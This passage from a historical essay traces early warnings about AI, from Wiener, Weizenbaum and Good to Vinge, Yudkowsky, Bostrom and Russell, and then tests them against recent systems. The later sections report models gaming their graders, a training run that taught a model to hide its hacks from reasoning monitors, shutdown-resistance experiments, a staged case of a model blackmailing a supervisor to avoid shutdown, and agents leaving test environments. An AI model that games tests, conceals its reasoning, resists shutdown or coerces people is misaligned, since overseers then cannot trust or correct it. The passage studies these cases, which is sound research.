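Weizenbaum went further in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, a reviewer said the book's purpose was to show that there are things computers should not do and research that people should not do. McCarthy wrote a hostile review of the book, and he and Weizenbaum then exchanged replies.

McCarthy had read Weizenbaum's book as arguing that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had written the opposite, and saw "no way to put a bound" on how intelligent a computer might become. Dreyfus and Taube had argued from the limits of machines, but Weizenbaum's objection was that a computer, however intelligent, would learn about the world through experiences quite unlike a person's. He thought its intelligence would therefore always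 be alien in some human matters, and that people should not let it decide those matters.

They argued about the example of psychotherapy. Weizenbaum feared that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as an object. He compared the treatment to prefrontal lobotomy, which "cures" some mental disorders but does terrible damage. He also thought computer therapy would spread an image of human beings that would do too much harm to the whole culture.

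McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, replied that lobotomy isn't a cure if it destroys essential parts of the personality. He thought work on a computer therapist was premature, but saw nothing immoral in it if researchers tested for side effects as they do in medicine. He answered the argument about alien experience by saying that people who are both deaf and blind develop a view of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's.

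The reply about deaf-blind people is only partly convincing, because they still have human bodies and families and know they will die, and a computer would lack all of that. McCarthy's point about testing is stronger, because a clinical trial could show whether patients come to see themselves as objects. But a trial could not measure the harm to the culture, which would also affect people who never used the machine, and Weizenbaum offered no other way to measure it.

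McCarthy was also afraid of giving anyone the power to approve research. Weizenbaum had called some projects obscene, and McCarthy asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not committing an obscenity. The question was fair, because Weizenbaum had not supplied a rule. McCarthy added that when people put wrong assumptions into a computer and got wrong answers, he would blame the assumptions and not rationality itself. Wiener might have agreed, since the owner of his bottle factory had made that kind of mistake. But McCarthy's answer works only if someone can find the wrong assumption, and nobody can do that in a program nobody understands.

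Weizenbaum and McCarthy largely passed over the problem of programs that nobody understands. It is not among the five main points that Weizenbaum said McCarthy had found in the book, or among the subjects that McCarthy proposed for a public debate at MIT.

Michie disliked the book too. He wrote that scientists who believe, as he did, that reason and technology do more good than harm would react against "Weizenbaum's demagogy". But someone can believe that and still think a particular job is unsuitable for a machine. Powell observes that Michie and Weizenbaum shared a good deal, including a worry about incomprehensible programs. Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, was more generous than McCarthy or Michie. Although he had helped to create DENDRAL, he called the book a mosaic of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading".

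### Was it too early to act?

McCarthy said at the time of the Serbelloni meeting that it was "too early to speculate". Powell calls this disingenuous because the researchers had just spent five days speculating. She suggests that they really delayed because of threats to their funding and their own hopeful predictions about AI.

McCarthy had such hopes. In a speech he planned for the meeting, he wrote that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". He thought people could wait to decide how to use human-level machines until they knew enough to build them, and could then ask the machines. Green similarly suggested in his outline that computers might check proposed policies. Like Good, both men were counting on the machines to give trustworthy advice.

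Yet McCarthy saw more clearly than anyone on Green's list the danger of a machine that improved itself in ways nobody understood. He preferred to build machines whose intelligence people understood, but he knew that others might build the self-improving kind. He told Michie that for a machine whose task was to get its designer to press a reward button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. He considered the existing attempts at such machines too primitive to be dangerous.

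The threat to funding came from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who reviewed British AI research for the Science Research Council. Lighthill submitted his report in 1972, and the council published it the next year. He recommended moving money from "building robots" to biomedical and industrial uses, and he especially criticized Michie's work. Michie expected this, and wrote in February that Lighthill should "either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it". Powell thinks the report may explain why Michie added benefits to an agenda that had contained only threats.

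The dates fit, but this explains Michie better than it explains the others. Lighthill had no power over the budgets of Stanford, Xerox or Mitsubishi. American researchers had their own money worries, and by the following May McCarthy (1973) was writing about government support in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*. But the wording of the Serbelloni conclusion seems ill suited to protecting a budget. Lighthill had complained that the field had achieved too little, and the participants signed a statement that nobody had yet developed machine intelligence to a significant degree. Powell herself says more research is needed to work out how funding and faith in AI influenced each participant.

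There was also a case for waiting, because machines were still very limited. Michie's Nature article describes a robot arm at Stanford that could assemble a water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws without vision, and programs at Edinburgh that could stack rings on pegs. Michie listed seven abilities that an intelligent system would need, such as making plans, recovering from errors and learning general lessons from experience. Each existed in some experimental program, but no program had all seven, and researchers understood learning general lessons least. He remarked that a computer could guide a spacecraft to the Moon and back, but that a trip to the tobacconist would be much harder for a machine, because the stairs might be blocked or the door locked.

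Safeguards for such machines would also have been guesswork. Powell notes that researchers later largely abandoned the kind of AI the Serbelloni group worked on, and that the harms the group had predicted came from neural networks instead. A program that explained the hand-written rules of 1972 would have been little use for neural networks.

Powell's charge is fair when applied to the word "speculate" but not to the whole position, because a person can sensibly discuss what might happen while thinking it too early to act. McCarthy had also given Michie his reasons two months before the meeting, which suggests that he meant them.

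Whether waiting was wise depends on how long the preparations would take. Suppose good safeguards take ten years to develop. Researchers could then wait forty years to start if human-level machines were fifty years away, but they would already be too late if the machines were five years away. McCarthy thought such machines might take five hundred years or only five, so nobody could safely put off all the work until they were nearly ready.

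Some of the remedies did not depend on the design of future machines. An audit of important programs or a review board for robots would have been useful in 1972 and could have changed as the technology did. If Weizenbaum was right that governments were already relying on the systems he described, it was not too early to deal with them.

Michie, at least, acted as if the subject was already worth studying. After the meeting he asked for £4,000 to study it for two years with the same group, although Balfour had warned him that there "seemed rather little support" for the idea. He then tried to arrange another conference, on the Greek island of Spetsai, in 1974, 1975 and 1976. He invited a historian, Michael Hurst, and a Labour minister, Shirley Williams, but each time he could not find enough money or participants. Later he proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would include the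 social aspects of AI. The only preliminary reading he recommended was the paper by Firschein and colleagues.

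## How did the early warnings reach the people who now study AI risk?

The best-documented way the early warnings reached today's AI risk researchers is through science fiction, particularly through Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University. Few of these researchers are likely to have learned of the subject from the forgotten meeting at Serbelloni.

### Vinge and his readers

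In 1981 Vinge published *True Names*, a story about hackers who meet in a simulated world. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) used the story to discuss where programming was heading. He expected people to stop spelling out procedures and to express their wishes through gestures and examples. "Intention-understanding programs" would write the code, and users would not need to know how it worked.

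Minsky thought this was risky, because people who let a servant choose the means may learn too late that it has misread the goal. His examples were Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Monkey's Paw. Wiener, who had also taught at MIT, had used the last two in the same way. Minsky did not credit him in the passage, and may have got the tales from him or known them independently.

Wiener's bottle manufacturer knows that he wants money but mistakenly asks for bottles. On this point Minsky went further than Wiener, doubting that people usually have such a clear wish. He wrote that people who say they know what they want but can't quite express it are deceiving themselves, because their goals are ambiguous. Better instructions would not help an owner who has no finished purpose to convey.

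Minsky saw the greatest danger in programs that make themselves more and more powerful. People would be tempted to build such programs partly to avoid working out what they themselves wanted, and then "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead a program to put its own goals first. This argument combines Wiener's worry about badly stated goals with Good's idea of self-improving machines. Minsky did not mention Good there either. He took his examples from fiction: Williamson's robots, Colossus, HAL and the villain of *True Names*.

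Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that intelligent machines threatened humanity but wanted to build them quickly anyway. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints a passage from his book *Mind Children* (1988) in which he argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would come sooner or later, and that a bigger and more capable culture would be more likely to survive it. Good had also claimed that human survival depended on building such machines early, but Moravec gave reasons. Those reasons support building the machines eventually more than they support rushing. The virus is a better reason to hurry than the asteroid, because if an asteroid large enough to end civilisation arrives once in millions of years, taking an extra fifty years to work on safety adds almost nothing to the danger.

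Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's 1965 definition of the ultraintelligent machine, including the proviso about docility, and cites Moravec on the progress of computer hardware. Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and people can no longer predict what comes next. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had understood the runaway, but wrote that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

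Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed controlling superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. Cade had made a similar argument about governments in 1966, but neither he nor Wiener appears among Vinge's sources. Vinge also remembered hearing in the 1960s of Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them, and in his notes he asked readers to help him find where Good had written it.

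Much of the later discussion took place on the extropians mailing list, which started in 1991 and attracted people who hoped that technology would overcome human limits. In September 1998 its members spent two weeks debating Vinge's essay. One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing a book of Vinge's from the library and reading that the world would one day "pass beyond our understanding". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

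Yudkowsky did not take this as a warning. In the same post he accepted that superhuman machines might take people apart "for spare atoms", but still called the Singularity "the only sane way to go". In *Positive visions for AI*, Rudolf and Florence trace the AI safety movement to Yudkowsky and others on a later mailing list, SL4, who were both discussing an intelligence explosion and aiming for one. The idea that passed most directly from Good to Vinge and then to Yudkowsky was the explosion itself, and most of the work on controlling it came later.

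### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom added

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, write that the institute set out to build a safe superintelligent machine and only later turned to studying the dangers, though they could not establish exactly when this shift happened.

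Good had wanted machines to aim at serving human beings but had not explained how to give them that aim. Yudkowsky's most ambitious answer was "coherent extrapolated volition". The machine would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were, and it would act where those wishes agreed. This offers a way round Minsky's difficulty, because people would not need clear goals beforehand. But Burden and colleagues point out that it leaves open how much agreement is enough.

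Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had joined the extropians list in the 1990s, brought the subject to a much wider audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He quotes Good's 1965 paragraph in the first chapter. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. Wiener's bottle factory has the same fault but stops when the owner's money runs out, while Bostrom's machine is clever enough to get whatever it needs.

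Burden and colleagues explain that an obvious fix, asking for exactly a million paperclips, may fail because the machine can never be completely certain it has counted correctly. It therefore has a reason to keep counting, and could use the whole planet to do it.

Bostrom also developed a claim by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that most goals give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot pursue them while it is off. For similar reasons, it would tend to gather resources and resist changes to its goal. Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions already contained the elements of this argument. Several novelists had also imagined machines that protected themselves, but each described one machine with one goal. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that almost any goal would have this effect, so designers could not avoid the problem by choosing a harmless task.

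Removing a machine's reason to avoid being switched off is harder than it looks. Suppose a machine scores 10 points for finishing its task. If it scores 0 for being shut down, it gains by disabling the switch. If it scores 20, it gains by alarming people until they press the switch. Designers might try to make the machine indifferent by giving a shutdown the same value as carrying on. But Burden and colleagues describe a result by Nate Soares and others in which such a machine has a reason to take large gambles and to force a shutdown whenever one turns out badly. Soares and his colleagues stated the off-switch problem mathematically, so researchers could study it before anyone had built a superintelligent machine.

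### Russell takes up Wiener's sentence

Wiener's ideas returned to the discussion largely through Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) builds on Wiener's warning that people had better be quite sure of the purpose they put into a machine. That year he also contributed an essay, "The Purpose Put Into the Machine", to Edge's collection *Possible Minds*. Its editor, John Brockman, had asked scientists and other thinkers how current ideas about AI support or contradict Wiener's concerns, according to the review *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*.

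Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that AI has always followed a "standard model" in which people define a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Samuel's checkers program worked this way. Wiener advised people to make sure that the objective is right. Russell thinks they will almost never manage that outside a laboratory, so he proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn about it from them. Good had suggested something similar in 1982, when he imagined a machine that would work out theories of ethics from examples of behaviour that people called ethical.

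Uncertainty about what its owner wants can give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program in the bottle factory is deciding whether to raise production further. The increase is worth $100,000 to the owner if he wants more bottles and costs him $200,000 if he does not. The program can block the switch and go ahead, or leave the switch working and let the owner decide.

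| Program's confidence that the owner wants more bottles | Blocks the switch | Leaves it to an owner who is always right | Leaves it to an owner who is wrong one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $10,000 | $70,000 | $44,000 |
| 95% | $85,000 | $95,000 | $74,000 |

At 70 per cent confidence, blocking the switch is worth 0.7 × 100,000 − 0.3 × 200,000 = $10,000 on average. Leaving the decision to an owner who is always right is worth 0.7 × 100,000 = $70,000, because he stops the rise whenever it would harm him. The program therefore serves him better by leaving the switch alone, even if he sometimes makes mistakes. But at 95 per cent confidence, blocking the switch is better on average if the owner is wrong one time in five.

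Russell's proposal therefore works best when the machine is unsure and the owner is well informed. Wiener's manufacturer, who gets his accounts three months late, might be wrong far more often than one time in five. A machine that learns quickly would also become more confident. If its confidence were justified, overruling the owner might be good for him, but he would have no way to tell whether it was justified.

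### One tradition or several discoveries?

Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Singularity Institute when he compiled *AI Risk & Opportunity* in 2012, concluded that the ideas had grown gradually as they passed "from mind to mind" over many decades, rather than coming from "a Few Great Men". His timeline credits more than a dozen writers between 1863 and 1993, which is good evidence that the ideas did not come from only a few people. But it mostly records who published an idea first, so it is weaker evidence that one writer got it from another.

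The reception of Good's 1970 paper suggests that some ideas were not passed on at all. In it, Good made his argument about the off switch and called for an association to study ultraintelligent machines. The paper attracted some attention for revealing details of his wartime work with Turing, but apparently nobody cited it on machine superintelligence until a paper from Muehlhauser's institute did in 2012. By then the institute had spent twelve years doing roughly what Good had asked for. As late as 2006, Yudkowsky had written that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the subject to cite.

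Wiener was absent for even longer. Recent accounts still disagree about where the subject began. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both Wiener's 1960 article and Good's 1965 paper among its references.

| Work | Year | Names Good | Names Wiener |
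|---|---|---|---|
| *The Coming Technological Singularity*, list of sources | 1993 | Yes | No |
| *AI Risk & Opportunity*, timeline | 2012 | Yes, five works | No |
| Burden and colleagues, section on early ideas | 2023 | Yes | No |
| *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, account of origins | 2025 | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, references | 2026 | Yes | Yes |

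*History of AI Risk Thought*, an encyclopedia-style summary from within the field by pedrochaves, follows Muehlhauser and also leaves Wiener out. When a member of an online forum about AI risk came across Wiener's 1960 article, a forerunner he had not known about, he was struck by how much it overlapped with things the forum had already discussed.

One paragraph of Good's has probably had an unbroken line of readers, while later writers probably worked out most of the other arguments for themselves and found their predecessors afterwards. Muehlhauser came to the subject through that paragraph, before he had heard of the Singularity. Gaps in the record leave some doubt. The extropians agreed to keep their early discussions private. A reader of the timeline later found an archive going back to 1996, but the first five years are still missing, so someone may have brought up Wiener in 1993, for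 example, with no surviving record of it.

The later writers' agreement is stronger evidence if they reached the ideas independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful writer is twice as likely to conclude that machines could escape control if this is true as if it is false. Five writers who reach the conclusion separately multiply the odds in its favour by 2⁵ = 32. If four of them are repeating the first, the odds only double. The real case lies in between, because even writers who had not read one another often knew the same stories.

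People also use the history for opposite purposes. Arbesman, who writes a newsletter about technology, treats *God and Golem, Inc.* as an early discussion of alignment that readers should heed today. The Freethink article, part of a project about the panic that often greets new technologies, calls Wiener "the original alarmist". A long line of warnings can look like foresight or a series of false alarms. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue more generally in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about the future of AI are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not about the technology itself. The history of the warnings can't settle such a dispute, because each side already interprets it differently.

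### Reading the present into the past

People who look for early versions of current ideas are likely to find old texts that seem to express them. Russell quotes Turing's 1951 remark that people should expect machines to take control, and says he believes Turing had in mind machines pursuing "fixed objectives that are misaligned with human benefit". But the remark does not mention objectives. In the same sentence, Turing goes on to say that the machines would take control in the way Butler described in *Erewhon*, where they gain power mainly because people come to depend on them. Russell's argument may be right about machines, and he presents his reading of Turing as his own belief. But that reading takes a remark that points towards people surrendering control and turns it into a warning about machines that follow instructions too literally.

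People who choose old texts by today's concerns can also miss those who disagreed. One reader complained that Muehlhauser had left the sceptics out of his timeline. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, and nobody in the exchange named anyone. Samuel's refutation of Wiener had been in *Science* since 1960, but readers had no reason to look for it because the timeline didn't include Wiener.

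### What was left behind

Wiener had also written about nuclear war, owners who use automation only for profit, and workers whom machines would replace. The writers who later took up his argument about goals gave these subjects much less space. In *If We Succeed*, Russell lists autonomous weapons, surveillance, inequality and the loss of human roles in the economy, says that other essays in the same volume deal with them "admirably", and moves on to machines with the wrong objectives. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that even some sources that seem to define AI safety broadly then prioritize catastrophic risks.

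People usually defend this narrower focus by pointing to the size of the stakes. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine could turn out so well or so badly that alignment research has to come before anyone builds one. Many economists already study unemployment, but for years hardly anyone studied how to control a superintelligent machine. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* quotes Good's 1982 complaint that "the urgent drives out the important", but it also calls for a broader range of people than the engineers and science fiction enthusiasts who began the discussion.

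Some in the field doubt that the old writings deserve much attention. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the early mailing lists, told Muehlhauser that knowing who first had an idea did not seem to help anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied in a comment on *AI Risk & Opportunity* that the history reduces hero worship. He had also hoped to find a good idea that was new to him, but he found none. But he was looking for ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, so Wiener's writing on profit and Weizenbaum's on judgement would hardly have counted.

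The first histories of AI, by insiders such as Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, tended to celebrate the field's pioneers and present Weizenbaum's criticism as an intrusion. More recent historians have treated him as a serious social critic, and one of them, Zachary Loeb, describes him as "lonely" among his fellow researchers.

Scholars of technology make a related complaint about current work. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They want researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how people build and use AI now. Their findings are limited because they selected papers mainly about existential risk and left out the books and online essays where much of the debate takes place. They also found that many of the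 papers tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious or gaining similar mental states. Samuel's reply to Wiener would answer those papers well, but it would not answer Russell, who says explicitly that his argument does not need conscious machines.

A division of labour makes the most sense for unemployment, which researchers can study separately from the problem of control. It makes less sense for war and profit. Cade and Vinge both expected competition to push people into using machines they could not control, so a good method of alignment may be useless if rival governments or companies think they can't risk the delay. For that reason, Wiener's concern with the people who own the machines is part of the control problem.

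Weizenbaum's question is harder to fit into the later work. He objected to leaving certain human matters to a computer at all, and a better way of giving machines goals does not answer that objection. Alignment researchers try to make a machine pursue the right goal, and usually assume that it should then act on it. Coherent extrapolated volition leaves the most to the machine, which would also decide what people would want if they were wiser.

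## Which early arguments do today's AI systems bear out?

Weizenbaum's objection was about what people ought to leave to a computer, so no experiment can settle it. Most of the other early arguments were about how machines would behave, and researchers can now test several of them on working systems.

The leading systems are language models, large neural networks that first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further by rewarding certain results, such as code that passes a test. Many models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. People give a language model its goal in two places. The developer chooses what to reward in training, as Samuel did when he fixed the sign of the piece count, and the user later types a request. Wiener's warning about badly stated purposes has held up much better for the rewards than for the requests.

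### High scores for the wrong thing

In the summer of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. Like other recent models, GPT-5 can write out its reasoning before it answers. METR had an AI system read this reasoning and detected many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

An earlier METR post, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), gives examples of such cheating. When METR asked o3, another OpenAI model, to make a program run faster, o3 instead searched the scoring software for the answer it had already computed and returned that. On one set of research tasks, o3 gamed the score in 39 of 128 attempts. Samuel could block a similar trick in his checkers program by hand, but that is much harder with a model that can read and rewrite the software around it.

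The obvious response of penalising cheating wherever it shows can lead a model to conceal more of it, as Google learned by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words about hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not disclose rose from about 11.2 per cent to about 36.4 per cent.

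If the number of hacks rose in step with those features, there were 126 hacks at the end of the run for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by reading the model's reasoning would have thought the cheating was declining.

In a similar run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the grader, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning it in the other run. The run was small and not part of any product. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon itself rarely tried to game its grading during training, and they cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Good wanted people to watch a machine's motivation as they would a politician's. Written reasoning helps them do this, but it becomes less reliable once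 training rewards the machine for making it look good.

### A genie that understands

Unlike the harm in Wiener's folk tales, none of these failures came from taking a request too literally. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and usually work out what people mean, including much that people leave unsaid. A model asked to plan a bottle factory's output would very probably ask how many bottles the factory can sell.

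That removes one cause of trouble, but a system can understand what a user wants and still not do it. When METR asked o3 whether cheating of this kind fitted the user's intentions, the model answered no all ten times. Unlike the broom, o3 understood this, but it cheated anyway, presumably because its training had rewarded high scores. Bostrom had made the same distinction about ethics, between working out the right answer and having the goal of acting on it.

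Wording instructions more carefully helps less than Wiener's tales suggest, because the fault often lies in what the developer rewarded in training months earlier. But a model that knows what people want can also look for cheating in another model's work, as METR's reviewer did.

### Will a model let people switch it off?

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models, began testing whether models resist shutdown in 2025. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines its work in detail. Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Each model used a command to call up the problems one at a time. Partway through, the researchers told the model that using the command again would run a script to shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

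The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers wrote that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

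The first result is less alarming than it looks, because the models had orders to finish the problems and nobody had given them a reason to treat the shutdown as anything but an interruption. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind then clarified the strengthened instructions further by telling three leading models how to shut themselves down, by going on to the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers said the models would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, although a machine that wanted to survive should have resisted most strongly in that case.

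These results fit Samuel's account fairly well. The models showed little sign of a will to live, but they had a task and a script that stood in its way, which is enough for what he called a subsidiary intention. Clear orders solved the problem in the laboratory, but it took a second team of specialists to find wording that worked. An operator elsewhere would have to know in advance that the orders weren't clear enough.

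Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from the study. The task could not do serious harm, it was one task in one study, and most of the resistance that remained under the clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models. He also objects to Omohundro and Bostrom's general argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on. A machine may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would badly set back many goals. He grants that the experiments show some models resisting in some situations. But he denies that anyone can conclude, without further evidence about what else a machine values, that it would resist while destroying the world.

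The philosopher Elliott Thornley has also made the argument mathematically. He proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to stop people pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad questions how much this proof tells us, using the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks, even though, left alone, it would rather eat it. A machine might likewise prefer to keep working but still stop on request, though experiments are needed to find out whether training can reliably produce that behavior.

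Anthropic reported a more troubling case in 2025. Its model Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is much closer to Good's machine, which tries to influence the people who could switch it off, than to a program that carries on with its maths problems. The scenario was staged and included the blackmail material, so it shows what the model could do, not how often it would do it.

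Later evidence is mixed. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its models could resist shutdown, according to an article in The Register quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. Companies list remote risks in such filings as well as likely ones, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely resistance is. Developers also disclosed during 2026 that AI agents had left the test environments meant to contain them. This is a different failure from resisting shutdown, but it makes an off switch less useful because the operator may no longer know everything that needs switching off.

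### A proof that few could read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One person reading a line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need more than 23 years to finish it.

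Wiener had warned that understanding might come too late in this way. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A proof-checking program only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic, which doesn't require understanding why the argument works. People still have to make sure that the statement at the end really is the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes a tiny fraction of the time.

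Wiener was therefore right that machines would produce results faster than people could understand them, but he did not account for people checking results without understanding them. Good's proviso about asking a machine how to control it also seems a little more plausible for this reason.

Such checking requires an exact statement of what counts as success. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a diagnosis good for a patient, or what winning a nuclear war would mean. A proof also has no effects while people take the time to read it. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and reading it at the same pace would take about five weeks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer. The delay cost nothing, whereas the owner of Wiener's bottle factory was losing money every month.

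### Machines that speed up AI research

Anthropic has had more trouble keeping up with its own research. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had already failed to notice one. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

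Wiener's argument about late understanding applies here to a whole company. Scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) reveal faster progress only after the research behind those scores is over. Anthropic sensibly deals with this by counting expected as well as observed acceleration. This also makes the claim harder for outsiders to judge, because the company has not said which future models it has in mind or how much it expects them to speed up the work.

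METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best outside estimate. A small team spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures. On tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

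METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this implies that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

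Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to come first and then speed up progress. If METR is right, the speed-up has started with machines that do not yet surpass every person at every intellectual activity, and people still do part of the work. In that case, the speed-up does not require an ultraintelligent machine. A machine can speed up the design of its successors by doing some of the designers' work well, long before it could replace them.

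Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the finding implies a far larger effect on the researchers themselves. The argument in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has several steps:

1. Progress in AI comes from better methods and from more computing power. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth and computing power kept to its old pace, better methods would have to arrive three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
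2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so getting methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of work has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.

This suggests perhaps a tenfold gain by now, although Cotra stresses that it could be much larger or smaller. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold.

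Those self-reports may be unreliable. In an early-2025 trial, METR found that software developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they used AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), though they believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since, and METR (2026) thought developers were likely gaining more speed from them by early 2026, but its follow-up data gave only very weak evidence of how much.

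The volume of code is a more objective measure, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagreed. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. If it takes half of the researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 as long, which raises output about 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double it. Another objection, raised when Kwa posted the argument for discussion, was that a team that can test more ideas may still find good ones about as often as before.

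Other evidence gives some support to people who expect slower progress. Google concluded in October 2026 that its AI research had not significantly accelerated from end to end, and that people remained involved even where AI had taken over some components. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found faster progress on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models. A new kind of model can cause a jump without causing a continuing rise. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered other explanations for an earlier run of strong results from Anthropic, including a fluke, catching up after a slow period, and an unusually large training run that the company could not keep repeating.

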